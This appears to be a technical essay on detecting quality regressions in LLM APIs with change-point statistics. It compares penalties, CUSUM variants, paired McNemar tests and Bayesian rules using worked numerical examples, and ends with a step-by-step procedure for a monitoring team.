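Customers can take release dates from model launches, changelogs and notices in the product. OpenAI's *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian edition of the company's release notes, is a typical source. Its entry for 26 October announces GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. According to the notes, the model is still rolling out in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and users can try it once it reaches their account. A customer may therefore get the model after the published date, so the list should use the date the customer got it.

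Customers also have to check which product an entry applies to. In *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, van Weelie (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give shorter and more direct answers, but kept the name. The update concerned the model's behaviour in ChatGPT, not what it could do in the API. A team that watched only for new model names would have missed it. If a team testing the API had added the date, it would have lowered its penalty on a day when nothing relevant happened.

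Customers should also list their own changes, such as a new prompt or a new version of the library that sends the requests. They know these dates exactly.

Status pages are of limited use as a source of dates. The dates are precise but usually appear only after the fault is over, as with Sonnet 4 in 2025. They are also selective, since companies open incidents in response to complaints. A customer who adds 5 August to the list in September and then tests it at the lower threshold makes the same mistake as economists who test for a growth slowdown in 1974 as if they had chosen that year in advance. Both treat a date chosen after the fact as if it had been known beforehand. The entry can still help explain a change point that the customer had already found.

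### The dates available to an outside auditor

An auditor who follows many providers must rely on public changelogs of uneven quality, but can also produce dates independently with a token-probability probe. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that such a probe costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. The auditor could run it every hour, treat each flag as a known date, and lower the penalty for a change point in the evaluation scores at that date. If the auditor fixes the rule for raising a flag in advance, and the probe's noise is unrelated to the noise in the scores, this does not involve choosing dates by looking at the scores.

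Such a list would be short, so each date on it could receive a larger share of the false-alarm allowance. Suppose the probe flags one date in the 120-day record and the auditor assigns it half of the 5% allowance, which would make the penalty at that date about 5.0. If that date is day 90 and the pass rate fell by one point, the auditor would detect the drop about 53% of the time, compared with 34% if the auditor split the same half among four release dates. No published study appears to have tried this combination.

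Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. To find prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, it sends random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keeps those that get more than one answer. A tiny change to the model can make one of the two tokens more likely. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and easily found such prompts for most of them.

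Neither probe would have dated all the Anthropic incidents. Both send their requests to an API, so they could not have detected the changes to Claude Code in 2026. The misrouting of 2025 would also have been hard to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an average of 0.2 of the 24 hourly readings in a day are affected. Even at the peak rate of 16%, only about four would be.

### What an incomplete list costs

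The higher penalty applies to every regression that begins on an unlisted date. The table shows the estimated overall chance of catching a drop if one regression in seven begins on a listed date, as in the Anthropic incidents. The estimates use the three earlier penalties with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, with 90 scores before the drop and 30 after, and assume that every drop on an unlisted date is far from any release.

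| Penalty | One-point drop | Two-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 9.6 | 22% | 94% |
| Split allowance, 7.5 on release dates and 11.1 elsewhere | 18% | 91% |
| Pi-Change, 6.6 on release dates and up to 16.2 elsewhere | 9% | 76% |

With such a list, the team would do better to ignore the dates. The Pi-Change penalty misses about a quarter of two-point drops, four times as many as the constant penalty. The split allowance loses only three or four percentage points, which is tolerable for a customer with good reason to think the Anthropic cases are unrepresentative.

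Assuming 30 days of scores after the drop is also optimistic. Of the seven changes, only the lower reasoning effort clearly lasted longer than that, and the prompt edit lasted four days.

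## Gradual, partial and hidden regressions

The calculations so far have been for a regression that happens overnight and lowers the average score on the whole test. Truong and colleagues point out that the choice of segment cost determines which kinds of change a search can find. The cost used here compares constant levels, so it is poor at detecting a regression that builds up over weeks or affects only a few requests, and it can't detect one that leaves the average unchanged.

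### A two-point decline over 60 days

In a 150-day version of the worked example, the release after day 90 makes the pass rate fall evenly from 70% to 68% over the next 60 days.

PELT can't represent a slope, so it fits constant levels to the decline. Without noise, the best single change point falls near day 112, about three weeks after the decline began. Its gain is about 11.3, compared with about 34 for an abrupt two-point drop after day 90. A constant penalty of 2 ln 150 ≈ 10.0 is therefore just low enough to detect the decline. But the reported change is dated too late, and its size is only 1.3 points, although the model is two points worse by day 150.

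Pi-Change with β = λ = 10.0 and a spread of three days misses the decline. The penalty at day 112 is about 20. At the release date the penalty is 10.0, but the gain is only about 8.6, because the days after the release include several weeks when the decline was still small. The gain doesn't exceed the penalty on any day in between either.

The two date-informed penalties with a false-alarm rate of about 5% do better. Their settings in the table are those from the 120-day record.

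| Penalty | Best change point without noise | Gain there | Penalty there | Result without noise | Chance of passing there with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Day 112 | 11.3 | 10.0 | Found | 58% |
| Pi-Change, β = λ | Day 90 | 8.6 | 10.0 | Missed | 41% |
| Pi-Change, lower β | Day 90 | 8.6 | 6.6 | Found | 64% |
| Split allowance | Day 90 | 8.6 | 7.5 | Found | 57% |

The last two penalties also give the right date, because the decline starts at a release and the discount pulls the change point back to it. If the same decline had started without a release, the gain of 11.3 would have barely exceeded the split allowance's penalty of 11.1 and fallen short of the lowered Pi-Change's penalty of about 16.

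Widening the kernel to a spread of 30 days would let Pi-Change with β = λ detect the decline and place it near day 105. But the releases are only 20 to 25 days apart, so the kernels would overlap and make the penalty nearly flat, within about 1% of β from day 20 to day 90. A one-sided kernel has much the same problem when releases are this close together.

Steeper declines produce several steps. If the pass rate fell by six points over the 60 days, PELT with a constant penalty would report two changes, after about days 103 and 126. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (Fryzlewicz, 2014) reports the same behaviour for a different step detector on simulated series with sloping sections. The detector found no changes on nearly flat slopes, put false change points in the middle of steeper ones, and added more near the edges when the slopes were steeper still. A team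 that treats each step as a separate incident will look for several causes when there is only one.

Jacobs and Chen say that they designed Pi-Change for abrupt changes and that users should first model or remove any strong trend. That advice suits a series with a known seasonal pattern. But when a team monitors evaluation scores, a downward trend may be the regression they are looking for, and removing the trend would hide it.

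### Fitting a slope instead of a step

*Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) introduced CPOP, an algorithm that fits straight lines joined at the change points. The paper applied it to the rotation of a bacterium, where a model with constant levels had split steady turning into many short pauses.

PELT can't fit such a chain. Its recursion only works if the earlier segments can be replaced without affecting the last one, but here the last line has to start where the previous line ended. CPOP therefore stores the lowest total for every possible level on each day. This takes more computing but is still practical for a few hundred scores.

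Taking day-to-day differences turns a change in slope into a change in average, which PELT can look for, but Fearnhead and Grose (2022) warn in *cpop* that this throws away much of the information. In the running example, the average difference moves from 0 to −1/30 of a point while the noise variance doubles to 8.4, so the gain is about 0.005.

CPOP would not flag the slow decline either. With no change points, it fits one straight line through the whole record, and a line that falls by about 1.8 points over 150 days fits quite well. Adding a bend at day 90 improves the fit by only 4.1, far less than the usual penalty of 2 ln n, so the team would see a steady decline since day 1 and no change point. A monitor should instead use no change as its default.

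One way to detect a gradual decline is to test for a ramp at each release, flat before it and a sloping straight line afterwards. For the slow decline, the ramp has a gain of 13.3 at day 90, compared with 8.6 for a step. With a penalty of 7.5, this raises the chance of catching the decline there from 57% to 82%. The ramp fits an abrupt two-point drop less well, with a gain of 22 compared with 34 for a step. Testing both shapes at all four releases would require a penalty of at most 8.7, and the ramp would then catch the decline about 76% of the time. These figures assume that the decline starts at the release and continues to the end of the record.

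A slow decline is hard to date even when the fitted model has the right shape. For a jump of size κ, *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) gives a best possible dating error of about σ²/κ², or one day for a two-point drop. For a change in slope of b points per day, *Localising change points in piecewise polynomials of general degrees* (Yu, Chatterjee and Xu, 2020) gives a bound of roughly (σ²/b²)^(1/3), or about 16 days for the slow decline. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.) Testing more often also helps less with a change in slope than with a jump. By the rate proved in *Consistency of penalized maximum likelihood estimation for multidimensional change-in-velocity detection* (2026), halving the error for a change in slope takes about four times as many scores over the same period, while for a jump it takes about twice as many. When releases are three weeks apart,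 the scores alone will often fail to show which one started a decline.

A team may not need to know when a decline began. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) tests whether the average has moved away from a baseline by more than a chosen amount. If the team sets that amount at one point, the slow decline passes it at day 120.

Correlated noise makes these regressions harder to detect. For example, the apparent surge in global warming that Grantham and colleagues discuss would have to be at least 55% larger to be distinguishable from such noise.

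### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout can turn an abrupt regression into a gradual one. While the provider moves traffic to the new version, the average score is a mixture:

average = (1 − p) × old pass rate + p × new pass rate

Here p is the share of requests that the new version answers. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) similarly simulates gradual drift by slowly raising the share of a digit that was absent from the data at first.

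Suppose the release after day 90 makes the model three points worse, and the provider sends the new version 5%, 25% and then 50% of requests for five days each before switching everyone. The average score falls to 0.15, 0.75, 1.5 and finally 3 points below its original level. With data up to day 120, the best single change point is at day 100, with a gain of about 26, compared with about 48 if the provider had switched everyone at once. The regression is still easy to find, but both PELT and the split allowance date it ten days after the rollout began.

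Spreading the split allowance's discount of 3.6 over a 15-day rollout doesn't help, because the discount should then shrink by 2 ln 15 ≈ 5.4, so none of it is left.

A provider can do better by keeping a separate score for each version, since it knows which version answered each request. If the 500 daily test items follow the same split as the traffic, then by day 105 the new version has answered 2,000 items and the old one 5,500. A three-point difference between them has a gain of about 6.3, above the threshold of 3.84 for a single planned comparison. In the combined series, no change point has a gain above 2.7 by then. Because the versions are compared on the same days, an outage or a faulty grader is also likely to affect both.

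Customers usually can't separate the versions. If the provider moves whole accounts, a customer who tests from one account sees an abrupt drop on the day that account moves, which could be any day of the rollout.

### Large drops in a small share of requests

Some regressions affect only a minority of requests. If the pass rate falls by ten points in 5% of cases, the average falls by only half a point. With 90 days of scores before the drop and 30 after, the gain is about 1.3. For the gain to reach 9.6, the team would need about 320 days of scores on each side of the drop.

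The drop is easier to detect if the team knows which cases to look at. Suppose the affected 5% are all questions about law, and the team keeps a separate series for them. This series has only 25 items a day, so its variance is 84 instead of 4.2, but it shows the full ten-point drop. The gain is about 27, twenty times as large as in the combined series. If the team watches 20 such groups, it has to raise the penalty by about 2 ln 20 ≈ 6.0, to 15.6, which is still below the gain.

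But splitting helps only if the groups match the fault. Sorting by subject won't help if the fault affects long conversations in every subject. Splitting also weakens the evidence for a regression that affects everything equally, because each group has only a twentieth of the gain, so the team should also keep the overall series.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) simulated this trade-off for tests that compare two versions of a model on several tasks. Pooling all the answers worked best when every task got worse. When only one did, testing the largest drop, adjusted for each task's noise, worked better. A third method, which combines the separate results for each task, performed between the two.

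Real updates affect subjects differently. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on the 500 general-knowledge questions but fell by 3.2 points on the 57 medical questions among them. So few questions give only weak evidence about medicine in general, but the drop would matter to a hospital using the model.

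### Comparing answers question by question

If the team asks the same questions before and after a release, it can compare the answers one by one. Let b be the number of questions that went from pass to fail, and c the number that went from fail to pass. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores every question whose result stayed the same and computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two versions are equally good, b and c should be about equal, and this number approximately follows the same chi-squared distribution as the gain at a fixed date. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that tests only for drops.

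The researchers tried the test on a small Llama model with about 25,000 questions. Storing the model's working memory at lower precision reduced accuracy by 0.79 points. About 1,240 answers went from pass to fail and 1,040 from fail to pass, which gives a test statistic of about 17, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. An analyst who treated the two scores as independent would have got a standard error of about 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and might have dismissed the drop as noise. The test also flagged a drop of 0.3 points on a larger model, but the evidence was weaker because the pooled p-value was 0.025 and the researchers were running three tests, any of which could raise the flag.

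Precision like this takes a lot of testing, since the test set was 50 times the size of the example team's. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose results never vary. When they asked the original model each of the 12,032 questions in a large benchmark ten times, it always passed or always failed 5,604 of them. Removing those questions would still have kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two later comparisons.

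It would be an error to apply this blindly to a monitor, because a question that the model always passes can only get worse.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked at questions that an older Llama model had passed at least 80% of the time, leaving out those that both it and the updated version always passed. The updated version did reliably worse on 105 of these 187 questions and reliably better on none. Some of this imbalance is expected, because pass rates that start high have little room to rise, but they also have the furthest to fall.

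A team also can't save money by watching only the questions on which the model seems unsure. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. In one case, a Qwen model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal switched to the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers went wrong, and no single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

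### When gains and losses cancel

If b and c are equal, McNemar's test reports nothing, and neither does the average.

Kübler and colleagues found a similar case, in which storing the small Llama model in an 8-bit format changed its accuracy by only 0.04 points but flipped 8.7% of the results. But flips alone don't prove that behaviour changed in a way that matters. Running the unmodified model a second time flipped 1.3% of results, and running it on different chips or serving software flipped up to 2.8%, because tiny rounding differences can change the answers.

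Repeating each question separates lasting changes from chance. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. When they shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. The table shows their results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

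| Benchmark | Change in average | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every comparison in the study had changes in both directions. These were announced upgrades between models with different names, and Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores could still rise or fall. The shares are therefore weak evidence of how often such changes occur when a model's name stays the same. Cacioli found reliable changes in 21% and 28% of questions in two families of small models whose average scores rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points. His evidence is weaker, since in one family the number of worsened questions was no higher than shuffling the version labels could produce.

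Collecting only one answer per question can miss many regressions. In Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, 202 results got reliably worse, but a single answer from each model went from right to wrong in only 87 of them. Cacioli similarly found that single answers missed 42% of reliable changes.

A team that asks the same 500 questions every day already collects repeated answers to each question, and only has to store the individual results to use them. With 25 days of results on each side of a release, it has 25 answers per question from each version, enough to identify questions whose pass rate moved by roughly 40 percentage points or more.

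The team can also track flips directly by recording each day the share of questions whose result differs from their usual one. PELT can search this series, in which losses no longer cancel gains. As with the drift statistic in *RADE*, a higher value may only reflect improvements or harmless changes, such as a move to different chips.

### Regressions that the test cannot show

A score near 100% is less noisy than one near 70%, so a one-point drop would stand out more. With 500 items a day, a fall from 99% to 98% after day 90 would have a gain of more than 50, compared with 5.4 for a fall from 70% to 69%. But the drop may never appear on such a test, because a somewhat weaker model can still answer easy questions.

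Many popular benchmarks are now too easy to be sensitive to regressions. Xu and Wu tested three models on 30 questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks, and looked for questions that at least one model passed between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 7% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, met this condition, compared with 70% from Omni-MATH hard. Harder questions restore the sensitivity, but new scores can't be compared directly with old ones after questions are replaced, so the team should run the old and new sets side by side for a while.

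A lenient grader can also hide a regression. IFBench has a strict grader and a loose one that forgives small differences in format. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A team using only the loose grader would have missed the drop, while a customer whose software needs an exact format would have had more failures. Recording both scores takes almost no extra work, because both graders use the same answers.

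Other regressions occur only in situations the test doesn't cover, like the Claude Code bug of spring 2026, which appeared only in resumed sessions. The cost of an answer can also rise while accuracy stays the same. On IFBench, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 95th percentile rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613. A team that pays by the token could record that percentile as another daily series, though this would slightly raise the penalty on all the others.

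## Running the detector day by day

PELT searches a finished record, but a monitor has to search again every time a new score arrives. If β stays fixed, this takes little computation, because PELT has already computed F(1) to F(120) and day 121 needs only one more step of the recursion. With a penalty of 2 ln n, which grows every day, the team would have to recompute everything. Interpreting the results is harder, because the latest change points are unstable and every new search is another chance of a false alarm.

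### Change points that appear, move and vanish

Suppose the scores have been exactly 70% for 90 days, and on day 91 an outage pushes the score down to 63%. With a noise variance of 4.2, a change point at day 90 has a gain of 11.5, which exceeds the penalty of 9.6, so PELT reports it. On day 92 the score returns to 70%, and the gain from a change point at day 90 falls to 5.7. Isolating the bad day would take two change points, which together need a gain of 19.2, so PELT no longer reports a change.

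Separating an odd score from the rest of the record usually takes two change points, one before it and one after, but on the last day it takes only one, so the newest score is the easiest to mistake for a change.

After a real two-point drop, the reported change-point date may also shift back and forth for weeks, because a given neighbouring day fits better than the true one almost a third of the time. The team should record the day of the first alarm separately from the current estimate of when the drop began, and should not count each new estimate as a new incident.

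### What daily checking does to the threshold

Suppose the model gets two points worse after 90 stable days. As before, the noise-free gain passes 9.6 on the 12th day after the drop. It passes 6.2, the threshold for four known dates, on the 8th day. Noise will make actual detection earlier or later.

Both thresholds are set for a single search. A team that searches every day for 120 days, and raises an alarm the first time any gain exceeds 9.6, will have a false alarm in about half of unchanged records instead of 5%. This and the next few figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed noise. Much of the increase comes from the newest day, which has a 0.2% chance of looking like a change in each search, or about 21% over the 120 days.

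Daily checking also raises the false-alarm rate for known dates. If the team checks one release every day for 30 days at a threshold of 6.2, the chance of a false alarm is about 8%, not 1.25%. The table shows the thresholds that bring the overall rate back to 5%.

| What the team checks every day | Threshold for one search | Delay | Threshold for daily checks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible change point | 9.6 | 12 days | 15.5 | 20 days |
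| Four releases, for 30 days each | 6.2 | 8 days | 10 | 12 days |

After the correction, knowing the date saves eight days instead of four. However, in the second row the whole false-alarm allowance goes to releases, leaving none for other days.

The corrected delays are long compared with real incidents. A three-point drop would take eight days to pass the threshold of 15.5, twice as long as Anthropic's April 2026 prompt edit lasted.

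### If changes can come only at releases

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that designs rules for data arriving over time. Its best-known rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To watch for a drop from 70% to 68%, the team converts each day's score y into a piece of evidence:

x = (2 / 4.2) × (69 − y)

CUSUM keeps a running sum, to which a score of 68 adds about 0.48 and from which a score of 70 subtracts the same amount. It resets the sum to zero whenever the sum goes negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The resets are needed because a drop might begin on any day.

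*Sequential Change Detection Revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) covers changes that can occur only at certain observable moments. One example is a building that an earthquake might damage, while sensors record its vibrations continuously. The paper's rule, extended CUSUM, uses the same sum as ordinary CUSUM but resets a negative value to zero only when one of these events occurs. Between events the sum can fall without limit, and an alarm can still occur at any time.

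He assumes that the events arrive at random with a constant average rate, independently of the noise, and that the level before the change and the size of the change are known. Under these assumptions he proves that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. Write μ² for the squared drop divided by the noise variance, λ for the number of releases per day and ν for the threshold. Then

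delay = (2 / μ²) × ( ν − 1 + e^(−ν) + (1 − e^(−ν)) / r₁ )

time between false alarms = (2 / μ²) × ( e^ν − ν − 1 + (e^ν − 1) / r₀ )

where r₁ and r₀ are √(1/4 + 2λ/μ²) plus and minus one half. Removing the last term from each formula gives the results for ordinary CUSUM.

The next table applies these formulas to a two-point drop, with one false alarm every 2,340 days on average (about a 5% chance of a false alarm in 120 days). The formulas assume that scores arrive continuously, so they are only approximate for daily tests.

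| Average time between releases | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 120 days | 6.2 days |
| 30 days | 8.8 days |
| 5 days | 11.3 days |
| 1 day | 12.3 days |
| Ordinary CUSUM, dates ignored | 12.7 days |

Moustakides also concludes, in general terms, that the advantage is significant only when the events are very infrequent. In the worked example, the four releases are infrequent enough for the advantage to be about four days.

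The rule is slow to detect changes that happen between releases. While the model is healthy, the sum falls by about 0.48 a day. If a two-point drop begins 25 days after the last release, the sum has typically reached about −12, and it has to climb back to zero unless another release resets it first. By Moustakides's formulas, the average delay is then about 25 days, twice that of ordinary CUSUM. Because the next release resets the sum, the average delay can't exceed the average time between releases plus the usual delay, or about 39 days here.

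### If a release only sometimes causes a change

Sezer (2010), in *On the Wiener Disorder Problem*, studies a Bayesian version of the same problem. Observable shocks arrive at random, and each has a known probability p of causing the change if it has not already happened. The observer tracks the probability Π that the change has happened. Between shocks, Π changes only with the evidence. At each shock, it jumps by p × (1 − Π). Sezer proves that raising an alarm as soon as Π passes a fixed threshold minimises the combined loss from false alarms and delay.

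Suppose one release in ten makes the model two points worse. A release then raises Π from near zero to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each noise-free score of 68 multiplies the odds by 1.61, so Π passes 95% after 11 days. It would take 7 days if half of all releases caused such a drop, and 16 days if one in a hundred did.

In Sezer's numerical example, an observer who sees the shocks does much better than one who knows only how often changes happen on average. But half of the shocks in that example cause the change, and the share of AI releases that cause one is probably far lower.

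This rule has the same weakness as extended CUSUM. When a drop begins between releases, the bad scores count as evidence that the last release caused it, but every good score since that release counts as evidence against this. After 25 good days, Π would take 36 bad days to reach 95%, unless a new release came first.

### Daily rules that allow for other dates

The team can easily fix this weakness in the Bayesian rule by giving ordinary days a small probability of change too. Bayesian online detection, a widely used family of methods, normally gives every day the same probability, but the team can use 10% at releases and 0.1% on other days. Common versions also estimate the new level from the scores, so the team doesn't have to guess the size of the drop.

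A Bayesian alarm at 95% is reliable only if the prior probabilities are right. Another kind of test limits the chance of a false alarm however often the team looks. For every possible change point t, the team computes a likelihood ratio, which is e raised to the sum of the evidence x since day t. In an unchanged series, this ratio has an expected value of exactly 1. The team then adds up the ratios for all dates, using weights that sum to one and counting each ratio as 1 until its date arrives. If the series never changes, the chance that this total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality (1939).

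The team can give release dates more weight. Suppose it divides half the weight equally among the four releases and the other half among the remaining 115 days. The table compares this test with the other two for a noise-free two-point drop.

| Rule | Delay after a release | Delay on an ordinary day | What the threshold controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 15 days | 15 days | Average time between false alarms |
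| Bayesian, 10% at releases and 0.1% elsewhere | 11 days | 18 days | Chance that an alarm is false, if the prior is right |
| Weighted likelihood ratios | 11 days | 15 days | Chance of any false alarm in 120 days |

With equal weights on all dates, the last rule would take 14 days to detect a regression, whatever its date. Giving release dates more weight therefore makes detection three days faster for regressions at releases and one day slower for others, a better trade-off than most of the date-informed penalties gave.

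But these delays depend on knowing the level before the drop and testing for a drop of the right size. With the evidence formula above, a one-point drop gives scores of 69, which add nothing to the sum, so the tests could miss it for months. The team can average the likelihood ratios over several drop sizes, though this adds some delay. PELT estimates both levels from the data, which is one reason it takes longer to detect a drop.

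Results on real data are less encouraging for the online rules. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) compared 25 methods on 174 series of speed measurements in which Mozilla's engineers had marked the changes. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. When each method used the single setting that worked best across all series, Bayesian online detection scored 0.67, PELT 0.66 and CUSUM 0.31. CUSUM may have scored low because it depends heavily on being set up for each series. The comparison used no release dates. It measured whether a reported change fell within five observations of a marked one, but did not measure how quickly the alarm came.

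### Comparing old and new versions on release day

All of these rules wait for evidence to build up at 500 items a day. If the team knows when a release is coming, it can collect the evidence at once by giving many items to both versions. The signed square root of McNemar's statistic also gives the direction of the change:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

As before, b counts the items that got worse and c counts those that got better, so a positive z means the new version did worse. If 60 of 1,000 items get worse and 35 get better, z is 25 / √95, or about 2.6.

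Kübler and colleagues show that the expected value of z is approximately

drop × √( number of items / share of items that flip )

The number of items needed therefore depends on how many results flip in either direction. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across four releases, the team can set the rate for each test at 1.25%. If 10% of results flip, the paired test needs about 2,400 items per version for an 80% chance of catching a two-point drop. Using separate items for each version would require about 10,000 per version. If answers vary a lot from run to run, as under Wang's theoretical curve, about 21% of results flip even between two identical versions, and the paired test needs 5,000.

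The test can also catch faults in the serving software. When Kübler and colleagues ran a compressed version of a large Llama model, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model in different software, which suggested a bug in the first program.

Testing more items on release days leaves fewer for other days. Four comparisons with 2,400 items per version would use 19,200 of the example team's 60,000 items, leaving about 340 a day. With the corrected threshold of 15.5, a daily search would then take 33 days instead of 20 to detect a two-point drop that began on an ordinary day. This makes the extra release-day testing a poor choice for a team that expects most regressions to begin without a release.

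The comparison also requires access to the old version. A provider can keep it, and a customer can usually reach it while both versions are on sale under fixed model names. But when a provider points an alias at a new model, edits a system prompt or retires a snapshot, the customer immediately loses the old version. The team can then only compare new answers with old ones it has stored. It should run a large fixed set of items while each version is available, and save the raw answers so that it can grade both sets in the same way. The stored answers limit what the team can detect, because it can't collect more from the old version later. Any change in the test software between the two runs will also look like a change in the model, unless results from a fixed reference model reveal it.

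### What software performance testing has already tried

For years, large software companies have run the same speed tests on each new version of a program and looked for lasting slowdowns in the noisy series of results. This is the closest working precedent for monitoring AI scores.

Mozilla's system tests one of the main code branches every four hours. It compares 12 to 24 measurements before a version with 12 from that version onwards, and flags a possible change if the difference is large enough. It then runs each of the untested versions in between several times and repeats the comparison to find the one responsible. Engineers known as performance sheriffs then review the alert.

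Even with these repeat runs, 12.5% of the 3,912 groups of alerts in one year were false, and another 31% remained unresolved. Investigating one false alert took an engineer about four working days. The system also missed slowdowns, since people had added alerts by hand to 6.8% of the groups. Besbes and colleagues found that requiring three of four other methods to agree raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.78. The share of marked changes caught rose from 58% to 75%, but precision fell from 99% to 86%.

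*BIPeC* (Lyu, Bach and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, tested on data from SAP's HANA database, that first marks possible changes with a sensitive Bayesian method and then uses PELT to confirm them. People can accept each change point, remove it, move it or leave it pending, and the system uses their decisions to adjust its settings. On 1,314 series, the combination had an F1 of 81%, compared with 38% for PELT alone. The gap depends partly on the scoring, and it narrowed to 93% against 78% when Lyu and colleagues counted the start of every series as a correctly found change.

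At both companies, people make the final decision, and people disagree too. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) had five experts mark each of 1,154 series from Oracle, MongoDB and SAP. Together, the experts marked 5,815 different changes, but all five agreed on only 618 of them.

In the same study, the average F1 of 12 methods rose from 0.70 with default settings to 0.90 with the best settings for each series. The second figure is an upper bound, because choosing those settings required knowing the answers. Binary segmentation had the best overall score in both cases. Exact search guarantees the lowest penalised cost but not agreement with human judgement, so this result doesn't contradict the case for using it.

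Thresholds from software testing are too strict for AI scores. Mozilla requires a t-statistic above 7, equivalent to a gain of about 49. With the example team's noise, a score would have to drop by five or six points to pass. The open-source tool git_perf runs PELT on performance measurements, and its source file *change_point.rs* gives low confidence to change points with few observations on one side. This is sensible because the last days of a record are unstable. But the default confidence threshold also requires a change of at least 29% of the previous level, so a model's pass rate would have to fall from 70% to about 50%.

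The biggest difference is that a customer of an AI service can't retest last Tuesday's model, while a software company can rebuild an old version and test it again.

### A procedure for a monitoring team

1. Log the dates before looking at the scores. For each release, the team should write down the time, the last test run on the old version, and which products the release affects. It should also fix the rule for which changes count, and use any date it finds after an alarm only as a possible explanation.

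2. Keep a detector that ignores the dates. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts, two of which its developer blamed on rogue employees, as Chauvin and colleagues recount. No release calendar would have listed those. The team should reserve part of its false-alarm allowance for ordinary days, and can add a token-probability probe where the service allows one. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year, over 2,000 times as much as such a probe. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a text-only probe at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives.

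3. Set the thresholds by replaying stable periods. The replay should repeat the whole daily routine, including the variance estimate and the lower penalties at releases, and stop at the first alarm. A 5% rate over 120 days means one false alarm in more than six years, so no team will have enough stable scores to measure it directly. It can instead build thousands of artificial records from randomly chosen blocks of, say, ten consecutive days, which preserves most short-term correlation. The team must not pick a period as "stable" because the detector stayed quiet, since that would make the threshold too low. Scores from a frozen model are safer, if their noise is similar.

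4. Plant artificial drops in copies of the real scores by turning some passes into fails, starting at releases in some copies and between them in others. The team should then replay the record day by day and measure how long each alarm takes. It should plant gradual declines and drops that last only a few days as well.

5. Confirm each alarm with fresh runs. About 5,000 new items, compared with the 90-day baseline, would confirm a real two-point drop 90% of the time and dismiss 95% of false alarms. This allows the team to keep the lower threshold of 9.6 for the daily search. It would get about 0.8 false alarms per 120 days, but only about 4% of unchanged records would have one that survived the fresh test. The delay would stay near 12 days instead of rising to 20, for an average of about 4,000 extra items per 120 days. If the team suspects a temporary problem such as overloaded servers, it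 should spread the fresh runs over several days. If the fault ends before the fresh runs begin, they will find nothing, so the team should record the alarm as unconfirmed instead of deleting it.
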